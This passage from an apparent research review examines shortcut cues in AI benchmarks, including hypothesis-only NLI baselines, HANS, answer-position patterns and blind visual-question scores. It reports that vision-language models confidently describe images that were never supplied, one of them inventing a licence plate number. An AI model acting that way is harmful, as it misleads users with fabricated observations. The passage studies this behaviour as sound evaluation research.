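In SNLI, "Nobody" scored 1.00 for contradiction over 52 occurrences, and "sleeping" scored 0.88 over 108. Most words that strongly indicate a label are rare, so the 67% comes from many small patterns in wording. Length also helps predict the label, since the median neutral hypothesis has nine words while 60% of entailed ones have seven or fewer.

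How well a classifier can do from the hypothesis alone seems to depend partly on how people built the dataset. Poliak and colleagues tested ten datasets, and on six of them a classifier that read only the hypothesis did better than always guessing the most common label. The gains were largest on SNLI and MultiNLI, the only two for which people were asked to write the hypotheses. In a third dataset, software had replaced words with supposed synonyms, and the pairs with bad grammar tended to be those without entailment. The task in a fourth was to decide whether a participant in an event was, for example, sentient. The classifier correctly answered yes for experts and no for a campaign, which reflects knowledge about the world rather than a quirk of data collection. It scored 86.6% on this dataset, above the best published result for a system that read both sentences (80.6%).

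### What a partial-input score proves

A high hypothesis-only score proves that a model can pass much of the test by a shortcut. It does not prove that a model given both sentences takes the shortcut. To get closer to that question, Gururangan and colleagues called an item easy if their hypothesis-only classifier got it right and hard if it did not. They then scored three standard models trained on both sentences (accuracy in percent):

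| | SNLI, easy | SNLI, hard | MultiNLI, easy | MultiNLI, hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DAM | 92.4 | 69.4 | 85.3 | 55.8 |
| ESIM | 92.6 | 71.3 | 86.2 | 59.3 |
| DIIN | 93.4 | 72.7 | 87.6 | 64.1 |

They concluded that the models rely heavily on cues in the hypothesis. The table gives a rough upper limit on this reliance. The hypothesis-only classifier gets every hard item wrong by definition, so a model that copied it would score 0% on those items, and DAM scored 69.4%. Suppose, as with the cows and camels, that DAM gives the classifier's answer on a share *p* of the items and is equally accurate on easy and hard items among the rest. Then *p* is the difference between its easy and hard scores, or 23% on SNLI. If the easy items are also easier for legitimate reasons, which seems likely, the share is smaller.

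The split also affects the comparison of architectures. On MultiNLI, DIIN led DAM by 2.3 points on easy items and by 8.3 on hard ones, so much of the difference between the two designs is not visible on the easy items.

Deleting easy items from the training data can create new cues. If researchers remove every contradiction that contains "no", the word then appears mostly in neutral and entailed sentences and becomes a cue for those labels. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing the cues across labels instead.

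Counterfactuals, which are altered versions of the test items, can show more directly whether a model ignores the premise. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) credits Srikanth and Rudinger with proposing this use.

A low partial-input score does not show that a test is free of trivial patterns, as Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) argue in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*. They built artificial datasets with trivial patterns that appear only when both parts of the input are present. In SNLI, they gave a hypothesis-only model a few trivial patterns from the premise, and it solved 15% of the items previously classed as hard.

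Even a tie between a full-input model and the baseline is ambiguous. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) introduced a test that was very difficult for models at the time. In its second round, a model given both sentences scored 43.3% and a hypothesis-only version scored 42.6%. The same full-input model, with the same training, scored about 86% on MultiNLI, so it is more likely that the new items were too hard for it.

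### Items that break the word-overlap rule

A hypothesis-only baseline cannot detect the cue of word overlap, because measuring overlap requires both sentences. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses use only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of other hypotheses. A model could therefore learn to answer "entailment" whenever the premise contains all the words of the hypothesis.

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, a test built to catch models that follow this rule. In one item, the premise is "The doctors visited the lawyer" and the hypothesis is "The lawyer visited the doctors". The words are the same, but the second sentence does not follow from the first. HANS also covers two narrower versions of the rule, one for hypotheses that are an unbroken stretch of the premise and one for hypotheses that are a complete clause or phrase within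 it. The test has 30,000 items from 30 templates. The rule gives the right answer on half of the items, so a model that follows it scores close to 100% on that half and close to 0% on the other.

MultiNLI provides little training signal against the rule. Of its nearly 393,000 training pairs, 2,158 support the rule and 261 contradict it. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis does not, so a model can handle them with a separate rule about negation.

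McCoy and colleagues trained four architectures on MultiNLI. The last three columns give accuracy on the HANS items where the rule gives the wrong answer. All figures are percentages.

| | MultiNLI | Same words | Unbroken stretch | Complete clause or phrase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DAM (ignores word order) | 72 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM (reads words in order) | 77 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN (combines phrases along a grammatical tree) | 67 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
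| BERT (transformer) | 84 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

All four models scored between 93% and 100% on the items where the rule is right. Crowd workers averaged 76% on HANS, and three linguists averaged 97%. The items are hard for people too, but the crowd workers were almost equally accurate on both halves, so their errors don't follow the rule.

Four very different designs failed in the same way, which suggests that the training data is the cause. McCoy and colleagues lean towards this explanation but also see a role for architecture, because SPINN did better than DAM and ESIM on the narrower rules after training on the same pairs. However, SPINN also received a grammatical analysis of every sentence, so the models differed in their input as well as their design. BERT's lead is also hard to attribute to architecture, because BERT was trained on a huge amount of other text before MultiNLI, and McCoy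 and colleagues say they cannot separate the effect of that text from that of the architecture.

### One hundred runs of the same network

Random seeds complicate the comparison further. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained BERT on MultiNLI 100 times. Every run started from the same pretrained weights, and only the order of the examples and the initial weights of the small final classifier differed.

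| Accuracy over 100 runs | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MultiNLI | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
| HANS, same words, rule wrong | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| – subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| – prepositional phrases | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| – passive sentences | 0% | 1% | 4% |

The architecture, data and training recipe were fixed, so the 50-point range in the second row comes from the seed. This variation does not appear in the MultiNLI scores, which lie within 1.2 points of each other.

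The range also weakens some conclusions from the four-architecture table. The 100 BERT runs scored between 1% and 14% on the unbroken stretches and between 3% and 24% on the complete clauses and phrases. SPINN's 6% and 11% fall inside those ranges, so another seed could have reversed its ranking against BERT. BERT's lead on the broadest rule is better supported because even its worst run scored higher than the other three designs, though their variation between seeds is unknown.

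McCoy and colleagues suggest that many solutions fit the training data equally well and that BERT's inductive bias is too weak to favour one of them. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work by Juneja and colleagues that supports the idea of distinct solutions. In that work, runs that follow the rule and runs that use grammar lie in separate basins, which are regions of low training error separated by weight settings with higher error.

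Variation also depends on the network. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 runs each of BERT's base and large versions on a smaller test of paraphrases. The standard deviation of the error rate was 0.80 points for the base version and 2.24 for the large one. Correcting for the limited size of the test set reduced these estimates to 0.21 and 2.08. Comparing single runs is therefore much riskier for the larger network.

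### Adding counterexamples to the training data

If the data is at fault, changing it should help. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen retrained all four architectures on MultiNLI plus 30,000 new examples from the HANS templates, equal to about 8% of the original training set. The experiment therefore varies both architecture and training data. The table gives accuracy on the HANS items whose two sentences use the same words but for which the rule gives the wrong answer.

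| | MultiNLI only | With HANS-like examples | Effect of data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DAM | 1 | 26 | 25 |
| ESIM | 1 | 100 | 99 |
| SPINN | 2 | 90 | 88 |
| BERT | 16 | 100 | 84 |

DAM and ESIM tie on the original data but differ by 74 points on the new data, which is the size of the interaction between these two designs and the data. DAM ignores word order, so it cannot distinguish "The doctors visited the lawyer" from "The lawyer visited the doctors", whatever data it trains on. This limit did not show on the original data because no design had learned to use word order reliably. The new examples also lowered DAM's MultiNLI score by 6.4 points, while BERT's hardly changed.

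The networks might have memorised the templates, so the researchers repeated the training without some of them. BERT then scored 100% on sentences with swapped subjects and objects, which it had not trained on, but 0% on passive sentences.

Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, used far fewer examples to test two explanations of BERT's failure. Either pretraining had not taught BERT the relevant grammar, or it had, but MultiNLI did too little to train BERT to use that grammar. They took sentences from MultiNLI and swapped subject and object, so that "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" became "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". A few hundred such pairs could hardly teach a network English grammar from scratch, but they might train it to use grammar it had already learned.

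With 1,215 added pairs, accuracy rose from 28% to 73% on the HANS items where the two sentences share the same words but the rule gives the wrong answer, and the MultiNLI score stayed at 84%. Accuracy on sentences with relative clauses rose from 33% to 83%, although none of the added pairs targeted them. Adding randomly shuffled sentences did not help. Min and colleagues trained the model with the added pairs 15 times and compared the results with the 100 earlier runs, so a lucky seed is unlikely to explain the gains.

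These results mostly support the second explanation. Accuracy on passive sentences is the exception. It rose only from 1% to 13%, perhaps because BERT had not learned enough about them in pretraining. Accuracy fell on the items where the rule is right, so part of the overall gain came from answering "entailment" less often.

### Multiple-choice tests without the question

The partial-input method also applies to multiple-choice tests. Poliak and colleagues took their idea partly from the Story Cloze task, in which a system reads a four-sentence story and picks the better of two endings. In 2017 Schwartz and colleagues had achieved the best result at the time with a simple classifier that used only the writing style of the endings.

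Language models can do something similar without special training. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, which found that models can reach considerable accuracy from the answer options alone. Its own test, on pictures and Polish culture, includes a related check that gives models the picture and the options but not the question. An answer counts only if the model picks the right option in every rotation of the list, so guessing yields 0.38%.

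The six models tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, scored 39.5% to 56.0% on the multiple-choice items without the question and 45.3% to 65.9% with it. The researchers had already reviewed items that models often solved without the question. The scores are probably high partly because some of the wrong options do not fit the picture. The same models scored 0% on free-answer items, which have no options to compare with the picture.

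### Questions that mean nothing

In *ABCD*, Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) removed all meaning from the questions and options. Their NonsenseQA test has 1,000 questions made of five to twenty random words, each with four options of one to six random words. A random draw decides which option counts as correct, so the words give no clue to the answer, and any score clearly above 25% comes from the format.

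The main cue is the position of the correct answer. Each prompt starts with five worked examples, and the researchers put the correct option in the same place, such as third, in all the examples and test questions. A model that continues the pattern gets every question right. The researchers repeated the test with other positions.

13 open models averaged between 40% and 95% in the usual format, where the options are labelled A to D and the answer is a letter. They differed in how they used the pattern. GPT-OSS-20B averaged 95%, and its written reasoning explicitly mentioned the answers in the worked examples. Qwen3-8B averaged 67% without mentioning them. Gemma-3-27B averaged 44% and picked up the pattern only some of the time.

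To reduce these effects, Nowak and colleagues replaced all the option letters with identical dashes and asked for the full text of the chosen option. A small language model then matched each reply to the option closest in meaning. Eight of the 13 models fell to between 27% and 33%, but GPT-OSS-20B still averaged 54%. Asking for the full text made more difference than changing the labels. The order of the options is still visible, so the protocol does not remove the position cue.

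The study is inconsistent about its control condition, in which the correct answers stay in random positions. In the text, all models score near 25% in this condition, but in the detailed results the scores range from 34% to 99%. No format cue could produce 99% with randomly placed answers, so the detailed figures are probably for a different arrangement.

Like a hypothesis-only baseline, NonsenseQA shows that a model can use a cue, but not that it does so when the question makes sense. With a meaningless question, following the worked examples is the only sensible strategy. Nowak and colleagues therefore also moved the correct answers in CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. The last two columns show how many points each model's score changed when the correct answers moved from their original positions to the position used in the worked examples.

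| | NonsenseQA, letters | NonsenseQA, dashes | CommonsenseQA change, letters | CommonsenseQA change, dashes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 95% | 54% | +10.1 | +0.1 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 89% | 37% | +25.1 | +1.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 81% | 36% | +2.5 | +0.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 73% | 29% | +25.5 | −0.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 67% | 33% | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 44% | 27% | +2.2 | +0.5 |

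Qwen3-14B used the pattern on most of the nonsense questions but gained only 2.5 points from it on real ones, while Nemotron-3-Nano gained 25. Replacing the letters with dashes nearly eliminated the gains on this test, but it did not remove every effect of position. On MMLU-Pro, a harder test with ten options, moving the correct answers from their original places lowered the score of another model, Phi-4, by 16.8 points with letters and 14.5 with dashes.

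The 13 models differ in architecture, data and recipe at once, so most comparisons between them cannot show which of these caused a difference. DeepSeek's model and Qwen3-8B come close to a matched comparison, because they have the same architecture but went through different later training. On CommonsenseQA with letters, the position pattern removed 45% of the DeepSeek model's errors but only 12% of Qwen3-8B's, a difference that must come from training.

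## Visual questions answered without the image

Each question in a visual question test comes with an image, which researchers can withhold just as they withheld the premise in the sentence tests. The blind score is the model's score when it is given only the question or, in a multiple-choice test, the question and the answer options.

Researchers have tested models without the image for about as long as visual question answering tests have existed. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the creators of VQA, a 2015 collection of questions about photographs, reported how well a model did from the question alone. A year later, on the multiple-choice test Visual7W, models that read only the question and the options were competitive with models that also saw the picture.

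Two later datasets addressed this problem. VQA v2 (2017) pairs a question with two images that call for different answers. For example, "What colour is the banana?" might come once with a yellow banana and once with a green one. A model that uses only the question has to give the same answer both times, so it gets at most one of the two right. VQA-CP (2018) leaves the bias in the training data but divides the original material so that the common answers are different in the test set. If most bananas in the training set are yellow and most in the test set are green, a model that learned to answer "yellow" without using the image will do badly.

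### Training a text-only model on the test questions

A blind score tells designers what a model can answer from the text with the knowledge it already has. It does not tell them what a model could learn from regularities in the test itself, for example that the answer to most counting questions is "2". To measure this, Brown and colleagues deliberately train a text-only language model, Qwen2-7B, on the test. Their Test-set Stress-Test has five steps:

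1. Divide the test questions at random into five parts.
2. Train the model on the questions, options and correct answers in four of the parts, with no images.
3. Score it on the fifth part, which it has not trained on.
4. Repeat with each part held out in turn, and average the scores.
5. Subtract the zero-shot score, which the same model gets before any of this training.

On multiple-choice questions, the score is the probability the model assigns to the right option. On numerical questions, closer answers score higher. The last column below gives the share of multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o answers correctly without the image. This is a different scoring rule, so the column isn't directly comparable with the other columns.

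| | Zero-shot | After training | Gain | GPT-4o, blind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 | 34.0 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 | 44.8 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 | – |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 | 46.6 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 | 52.3 |

VSI-Bench contains questions about rooms filmed on video, and CV-Bench contains questions about the number, position and depth of objects in pictures. Both use question templates, and their answers follow patterns. When CV-Bench questions involve choosing which of two objects is closer to the camera, a book is the correct answer in 60 of the 64 questions that include one, and a bookcase in none of 42. The dishwashers in VSI-Bench average 90.4 cm in their longest dimension, with a standard deviation of 3.4 cm, so anyone who knows the average can answer a question about a dishwasher's size without the video.

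MMMU, a set of college-level questions from many subjects, shows the opposite pattern. GPT-4o answers more than half of its multiple-choice questions blind, but training Qwen2-7B on some of the questions doesn't improve its answers to the rest. GPT-4o's success therefore probably comes from knowledge it acquired in pretraining (which may include the test questions) rather than from patterns in the test. Results from LLaVA-OneVision, a vision-language model with language components of three sizes, support this explanation, because its blind score rises with the size of the language component on MMMU but stays flat on VSI-Bench.

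The method can also distinguish between benchmarks that get similar scores in an ordinary blind test. MMStar consists of questions chosen to require the image. Qwen2-7B's zero-shot score on MMStar is close to its 25.5 on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions, but training raises the MMStar score by 5.4 points and the VSI-Bench score by 13.6.

The −0.7 on MMMU is not clear-cut, because the gain becomes +5.4 if the score is the share of right answers instead of the probability on the right option. The model also had fewer than 700 MMMU questions to train on in each round, spread over many subjects, compared with about 4,100 for VSI-Bench. Brown and colleagues treat every gain as a lower bound, since a stronger model might gain more. The subtraction also doesn't fully remove what the model knew before training. Qwen2-7B may already have a fair idea of the size of a dishwasher, and training on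 the other questions may only teach it to express that as a plausible number of centimetres.

### Removing the questions that text gives away

Models can also pick up these patterns without training on the test. Brown and colleagues generated 10,000 new questions with VSI-Bench's templates, using different rooms, and trained the video model LLaVA-Video-7B on them with the videos included. Its VSI-Bench score rose by 20.4 points when it was tested with the videos (from 36.7 to 57.1) and by 18.8 points when it was tested without them (from 25.9 to 44.7). Nearly all of the first gain is therefore available without the video, so that gain alone does not show that the model became much better at judging space. As with hypothesis-only baselines, this does not prove that the model ignores the video when it has it.

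Brown and colleagues then removed 54% of VSI-Bench's questions using hand-written rules that target predictable answers. They also tried an automated version based on AFLite, a 2020 method that repeatedly trains classifiers on parts of a dataset and drops the held-out items they predict most reliably. Their version repeats the stress test after each batch of removals, because removing some questions changes which of the others are predictable. They compared both methods with removing the same number of questions at random, to see whether the choice of questions mattered. The table shows how much the fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B gains from seeing the video.

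| | Questions kept | Score with video minus blind score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original test | 5,130 | 12.4 |
| Random removal | about 2,360 | 12.2 to 12.4 |
| Automated removal within each question type | about 2,360 | 14.1 to 14.7 |
| Hand-written rules | 2,362 | 16.7 |

With the hand-written rules, the blind score fell from 44.7 to 32.0, and the score with video fell from 57.1 to 48.7. These figures imply that video added only about 9 points on the removed questions.

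The gap widened by more than 4 points for only two of the seven models tested, the two with the highest blind scores. For the others, it changed by between −0.5 and +2.2 points. The hand-written rules also changed what the test covers, since they removed 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about direction but only 2% of the easy ones. There is also no one correct set of questions to remove. Brown and colleagues ran the stress test once with a language model and once with a simpler statistical model. Of the 1,132 questions removed in at least one run, only 68 were removed in both.

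On MMMU, where the stress test had found little to learn, removing the 100 most suspect questions raised one model's gap from 6.7 to 7.5, well within the range produced by removing questions at random.

### Frontier models without images

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, measured blind scores for four leading models of late 2025: GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. They used six benchmarks, three general and three medical. In the blind condition they left out the images but kept the prompts, which still told the models to answer from the image or video. They summarised each result as a ratio, which they call the mirage score:

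share retained = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

On average the models retained 70% to 80% of their accuracy. Averages for single benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones at the upper end.

The models often described images that did not exist, a behaviour Asadi and colleagues call a mirage. They wrote 200 questions that only make sense with an image, such as a request to read a licence plate, and sent them with no image attached. Across the models, more than 60% of the replies expressed no doubt and gave no sign that anything was missing. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, supplied a Texas plate number. When the prompt also told the models to rely on the visual evidence, a common instruction in evaluations, the rate for most models rose to between 90% and 100%.

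The researchers trained a small text-only model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large test about chest X-rays, with all the images removed. On held-out questions, it beat every frontier model in the comparison and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The radiologists had not studied 100,000 ReXVQA questions, so the result doesn't show who reads X-rays better. The experiment is a hypothesis-only baseline applied to medicine, and it shows that many of the answers can be predicted from the wording of the questions and options. Leaked test items are an unlikely explanation, because the base model came out about nine months before ReXVQA.

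Asadi and colleagues also compared two ways of asking GPT-5.1 the same questions without images. When they told it that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess, accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. On MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU, accuracy was lower with guessing in 23 subjects, higher in 5 and the same in 2. They infer that when the model behaves as though an image were present, it works in a different mode and uses hidden patterns that it does not use when guessing. The drop is too consistent to be luck, but the explanation is less certain, because the new prompt also asked the model to write out a reason for its choice, and the comparison had no control prompt of similar length that did not mention the missing image.

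Whatever the cause, blind scores depend on the prompt, so benchmark designers who use a "best guess" prompt to find questions that do not need the image will probably miss some. The researchers named the dataset in the prompt for all six benchmarks. This also raised Gemini 3 Pro's blind accuracy on the two medical tests where they checked its effect.

### Allowing for lucky guesses

The retained share does not subtract chance. A model that guesses at random on four-option questions scores 25%. If it scores 50% with the images, it has "retained" half its accuracy while knowing nothing. A fairer measure subtracts the chance score from both numbers:

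share retained above chance = (blind − chance) / (with images − chance)

Asadi and colleagues published the blind counts for three models on three benchmarks, which is enough to calculate both versions.

| | Blind | With images | Retained | Retained above chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% | 45% |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 73% | 57% |
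| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 55% | 35% |
| MedXpertQA, GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 75% | 64% |
| MedXpertQA, Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% | 31% |
| MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro | 32.2% | 68.8% | 47% | 25% |

The correction lowers the average from 63% to 47%, which is still high for tests of vision. It changes the result most for Gemini 3 Pro, the best model with images. The counts also conflict with the researchers' statement that blind accuracy always exceeded what the images added. For Gemini 3 Pro, images added 39.9 points on MedXpertQA and 36.6 on MicroVQA, in each case more than its blind score. The counts may come from a separate run.

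These calculations assume five options for the medical tests and four for MMMU-Pro, as Asadi and colleagues describe them. MMMU-Pro's standard form has up to ten options, but the same 1,730 questions also come in a four-option version. If the models were given ten options, chance would be 10%, and the three figures for MMMU-Pro would rise to 57%, 68% and 49%.

Chance may also explain part of the difference between medical and general benchmarks. One of the medical tests, VQA-RAD, consists of yes/no questions. A model that scores 70% with images and guesses at random without them would still score about 50%, or 71% of its original score.

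Asadi and colleagues propose a filter called B-Clean, which removes every question that at least one of the compared models answers correctly without the image. It removed 75.3% of MMMU-Pro, 74.3% of MedXpertQA and 77.0% of MicroVQA. But three models that guess at random would also remove many questions. The chance that at least one of them is right is

- 1 − (3/4)³ = 58% with four options
- 1 − (4/5)³ = 49% with five options.

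So the filter removes more than guessing would, but most of the way to 75% requires no cue in the text at all.

Another check is whether the models succeed on the same questions, as they would tend to if the text gave away a fixed set of answers. If their successes were unrelated, the blind scores in the table imply that the filter would remove 85% of MMMU-Pro, 82% of MedXpertQA and 79% of MicroVQA. The filter actually removed 77% of MicroVQA, only 2 points less, so the models' blind successes on that benchmark overlap little more than they would by chance.

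Luck does not fully explain the MicroVQA results, though. With images, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% on the full test and 15.4% on the questions left after filtering, which is below the 20% expected from guessing. Random removal would have left its score about the same. Part of the drop comes from the method, because the filter keeps only questions that GPT-5.1 got wrong without the image. If seeing the image seldom changes its answer, it will usually get them wrong again. The remaining questions also seem to be harder. Even if GPT-5.1 was right with images on all 456 questions that it had answered correctly without them, its total implies that it was right on at least 43% of the other removed questions.

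Asadi and colleagues point out that filtering changed the rankings on two of the three benchmarks. On both, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places, and the new order depends on about 5 questions in MMMU-Pro and 10 in MedXpertQA. Gemini 3 Pro stayed first throughout.

### Newer models and a steadier filter

Asking each question many times can reduce the effect of lucky guesses on a filter. In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) tested five smaller commercial and open models, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen3.6-35B, on 23,250 questions from 18 benchmarks without the images. They collected eight answers per model and removed a question only if more than half of the 40 answers were right, or more than 80% for yes/no questions. This rule still removed 40.7% of the questions. The average text-only accuracy was 51.2% on MMMU and 66.7% on AI2D, a test about diagrams.

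Yuan and colleagues then removed questions that nearly every model gets right with the image, and questions with faulty answers. Faulty answers are a particular problem for any filter that keeps questions that models get wrong. Of 695 questions that none of 12 models answered correctly with the image, 27.8% were defective.

The final set of 7,262 questions ranks 27 models almost exactly as the full pool did (rank correlation 0.98). The models range from very small ones to Gemini 3.1 Pro, so large differences in ability keep most of the order the same, though neighbouring models could swap places. The result still suggests that questions answerable without the image inflate scores more than they distort broad rankings.

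Vision-language models still answer confidently when the image is missing. *Detect Before You Leap* (2026) reports that this happens at rates of 57.3% to 75.0% across 14 models, including frontier systems. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) found that at least one of five commercial models could answer 46.1% of their questions without the image, though this figure includes lucky guesses. Seeing the image raised accuracy by anywhere from 1.2 to 77.3 points across the ten kinds of material they tested, so an average over many benchmarks can hide large differences.

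### When the text contradicts the sound or the image

Scores obtained without the image reflect the test more than the model, because the model may still use the image when it has one. *Mirage Probes* (2026) estimates whether it does by comparing a model's replies with and without the image. A more direct approach is to make the sources of information conflict, as in the cue-conflict pictures of a cat with elephant skin.

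The most carefully controlled version uses sound. In *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen*, Billa (2026) gave speech-capable language models recordings along with transcripts that had one detail changed, such as "five cats" where the speaker said "three cats". Billa warned the models in the prompt that the transcript could be wrong and told them to answer from what they heard. Across 57,602 recordings in eight languages, Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the text 16.6% of the time and GPT-4o 23.2%. Among the open models, Ultravox followed it 48.8% of the time and Qwen2-Audio 63.2%.

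Errors in understanding the audio explain only a little of this. From the recording alone, Gemini answered 97.2% of the questions correctly and GPT-4o 92.7%. Billa also replaced the recording with an accurate machine transcript, so that the models had to choose between two texts under the same instructions. Gemini then followed the wrong text only 1.6% of the time, and GPT-4o only 0.9%. The models can therefore follow the instruction, but they do so less reliably when the evidence they should trust is audio.

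How often a network follows the text can change with the prompt and the language. On English and Japanese recordings, Gemini followed the text 19.0% of the time with the standard warning, 3.8% when the prompt described the transcript as deliberately corrupted, and 33% when it had to write out what it heard before answering. Gemini followed the text 8.1% of the time in English and 31.8% in Chinese, while Qwen2-Audio did so more often in English than in Chinese. Billa suggests that differences in training data may explain this reversal.

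Two studies tested whether the models lose the sound or have it and don't use it. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Text Following*, removed only the conflicting text and looked at which answer the model then favoured. In 64.1% of conflicts, across five models, it favoured the answer supported by the sound until the text was added. Cho, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wins the Conflict*, identified the components of Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio that matter most for processing text and disabled them while both text and sound were present. In conflicts over numbers, this raised the share of answers based on the sound from 18% to 95% for Ultravox and from 44% to 85% for Qwen2-Audio.

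Information about the sound therefore remains in the network. Cho and colleagues also say that the text pathway actively suppresses it. Their experiment doesn't quite establish this, because the model had to pick one of two answers. Disabling the evidence for one answer would favour the other even if the two sources had only been competing.

Spoken language, like written text, can override the other evidence in such a conflict. In *One Waveform, Two Stories* (Wang, Li and Yoshino, 2026), a voice in the recording makes a claim about the other sounds in it. Five open models identified those sounds correctly 24.8 to 46.5 percentage points less often when the voice contradicted them than when it agreed. The voice and the other sounds both reach the model as audio, so a difference between text and audio inputs cannot fully explain the effect. The models may give extra weight to claims made in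 words, whether written or spoken.

### Do the datasets reward text?

A model's preference for text could come from its training data alone. Mullick, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Text Takes Over*, studied two collections of video clips in which the task is to name the speaker's intention, such as thanking or joking. On the smaller one, the text-only model Mistral-7B scored 82.9%, and the best of the small multimodal models scored 72.8%. Those two models differ in size and pretraining, so it is more informative to compare the multimodal model's scores on each type of input, which were 69.9% from text alone, 28.5% from audio and 17.8% from video. A speaker who says "thank you" is usually thanking someone. A model trained on such data would lose only about 3 points by using only the words.

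Ahmed and colleagues turn this idea into a general argument about how vision-language models learn. Standard training rewards a model for giving a high probability to the right answer. Compare the best possible model with the best possible model that ignores images. The difference in their training loss, the error that training minimises, is

loss without images − loss with images = I(A; V | Q)

The right-hand side is the conditional mutual information, which is how much the image V adds to what the question Q already tells us about the answer A. If nearly every banana in the training data is yellow, the image adds little information about the colour, and training does little to make the model use it. More data of the same kind does not change this. Ordinary training data also never includes a question with a missing or wrong image, so training does not determine what the model should do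 in that case.

### Looking for the cause in attention

Other researchers look for the cause in the architecture. Most of these models cut an image into patches and feed them to a language model as tokens, the same kind of unit as the pieces of words in the question. Attention assigns each token a weight that controls how much it contributes to the answer. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *When Language Overrules*, measured text dominance as a ratio:

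text dominance = average attention per text token / average attention per non-text token

In the last layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a word token received 33 times as much attention as an image token. In a video model, the ratio was 158. But there are far more image tokens than word tokens, so the image tokens together still received 54% of the attention in the first model and 51% in the second.

Wu and colleagues argue that redundant tokens spread attention too thinly. To test this, they repeated the non-text tokens ten times, which added no information. The ratio of average attention per text token to average attention per non-text token rose from 1.16 to 8.70 for audio, from 3.52 to 16.25 for time series, and from 0.20 to 1.35 for graphs. Much of this rise follows from how the ratio is defined. If the ten copies together had drawn as much attention as the original, the average per non-text token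 would have been a tenth as large and the ratio would have risen tenfold. It rose between 4.6-fold and 7.5-fold, so the non-text input as a whole gained attention relative to the text, and the experiment does not show a shift towards text.

The ratio is also a doubtful measure of reliance on text. Wu and colleagues sorted MMMU-Pro questions by the ratio in another model, LLaVA-1.5-7B. Removing the image cut accuracy from 30% to 10% on the questions with the highest ratios and raised it from 15% to 20% on those with the lowest. The groups were probably small, because these accuracies are all multiples of 5%. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model neglects images when it needs them most. An equally good reading is that a high ratio does not mean neglect, since the model clearly used those images. When the researchers discarded the 90% of image tokens that seemed least useful, the ratio fell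 from 15.6 to 3.5, but accuracy barely changed, from 33.2% to 33.7%. They caution that attention measures are diagnostic, not causal.

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *MaLoRA*, propose a more specific mechanism. Each token has a key, a vector that the network compares with its current query to set the attention weight. In three vision-language models, the keys of image tokens and word tokens formed clearly separate groups. On a statistical measure of distance, image and text keys in LLaVA-1.5 were 0.94 apart, compared with 0.01 to 0.02 for two samples of the same kind of key. The language model learned its queries mostly from text, so those queries may fit text keys better than image keys.

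The separation is real, but images and words would probably differ in this way even in a model that used both well. Zheng and colleagues also trained the keys to move closer together, and their method matched or beat the alternatives in all 42 combinations of model and benchmark. But the method also adds separate trainable weights for images and text, so the improvement may not come from moving the keys closer. Even if the separation causes the preference for text, the separation could have come from training rather than from the model's design. Comparing models with the same design but different training would help settle this.

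### Changing the training and keeping the design

Billa ran a small experiment on Ultravox, a model whose adapter converts speech into a form its language model can process. He trained either the adapter or the language model on the same mix of examples, some with conflicting audio and text and some with matching audio and text. Training the adapter made the model follow the text more often on new kinds of conflict, while training the language model made it do so less often. The preference for text therefore seems to depend more on how the language model weighs audio and text than on the quality of the audio input.

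Ahmed and colleagues similarly trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B further on different sets of examples, using the same settings each time. Some examples paired a question with a blank or wrong image, and the correct response was to decline. The middle columns show how often the model then answered as though the image supported the question.

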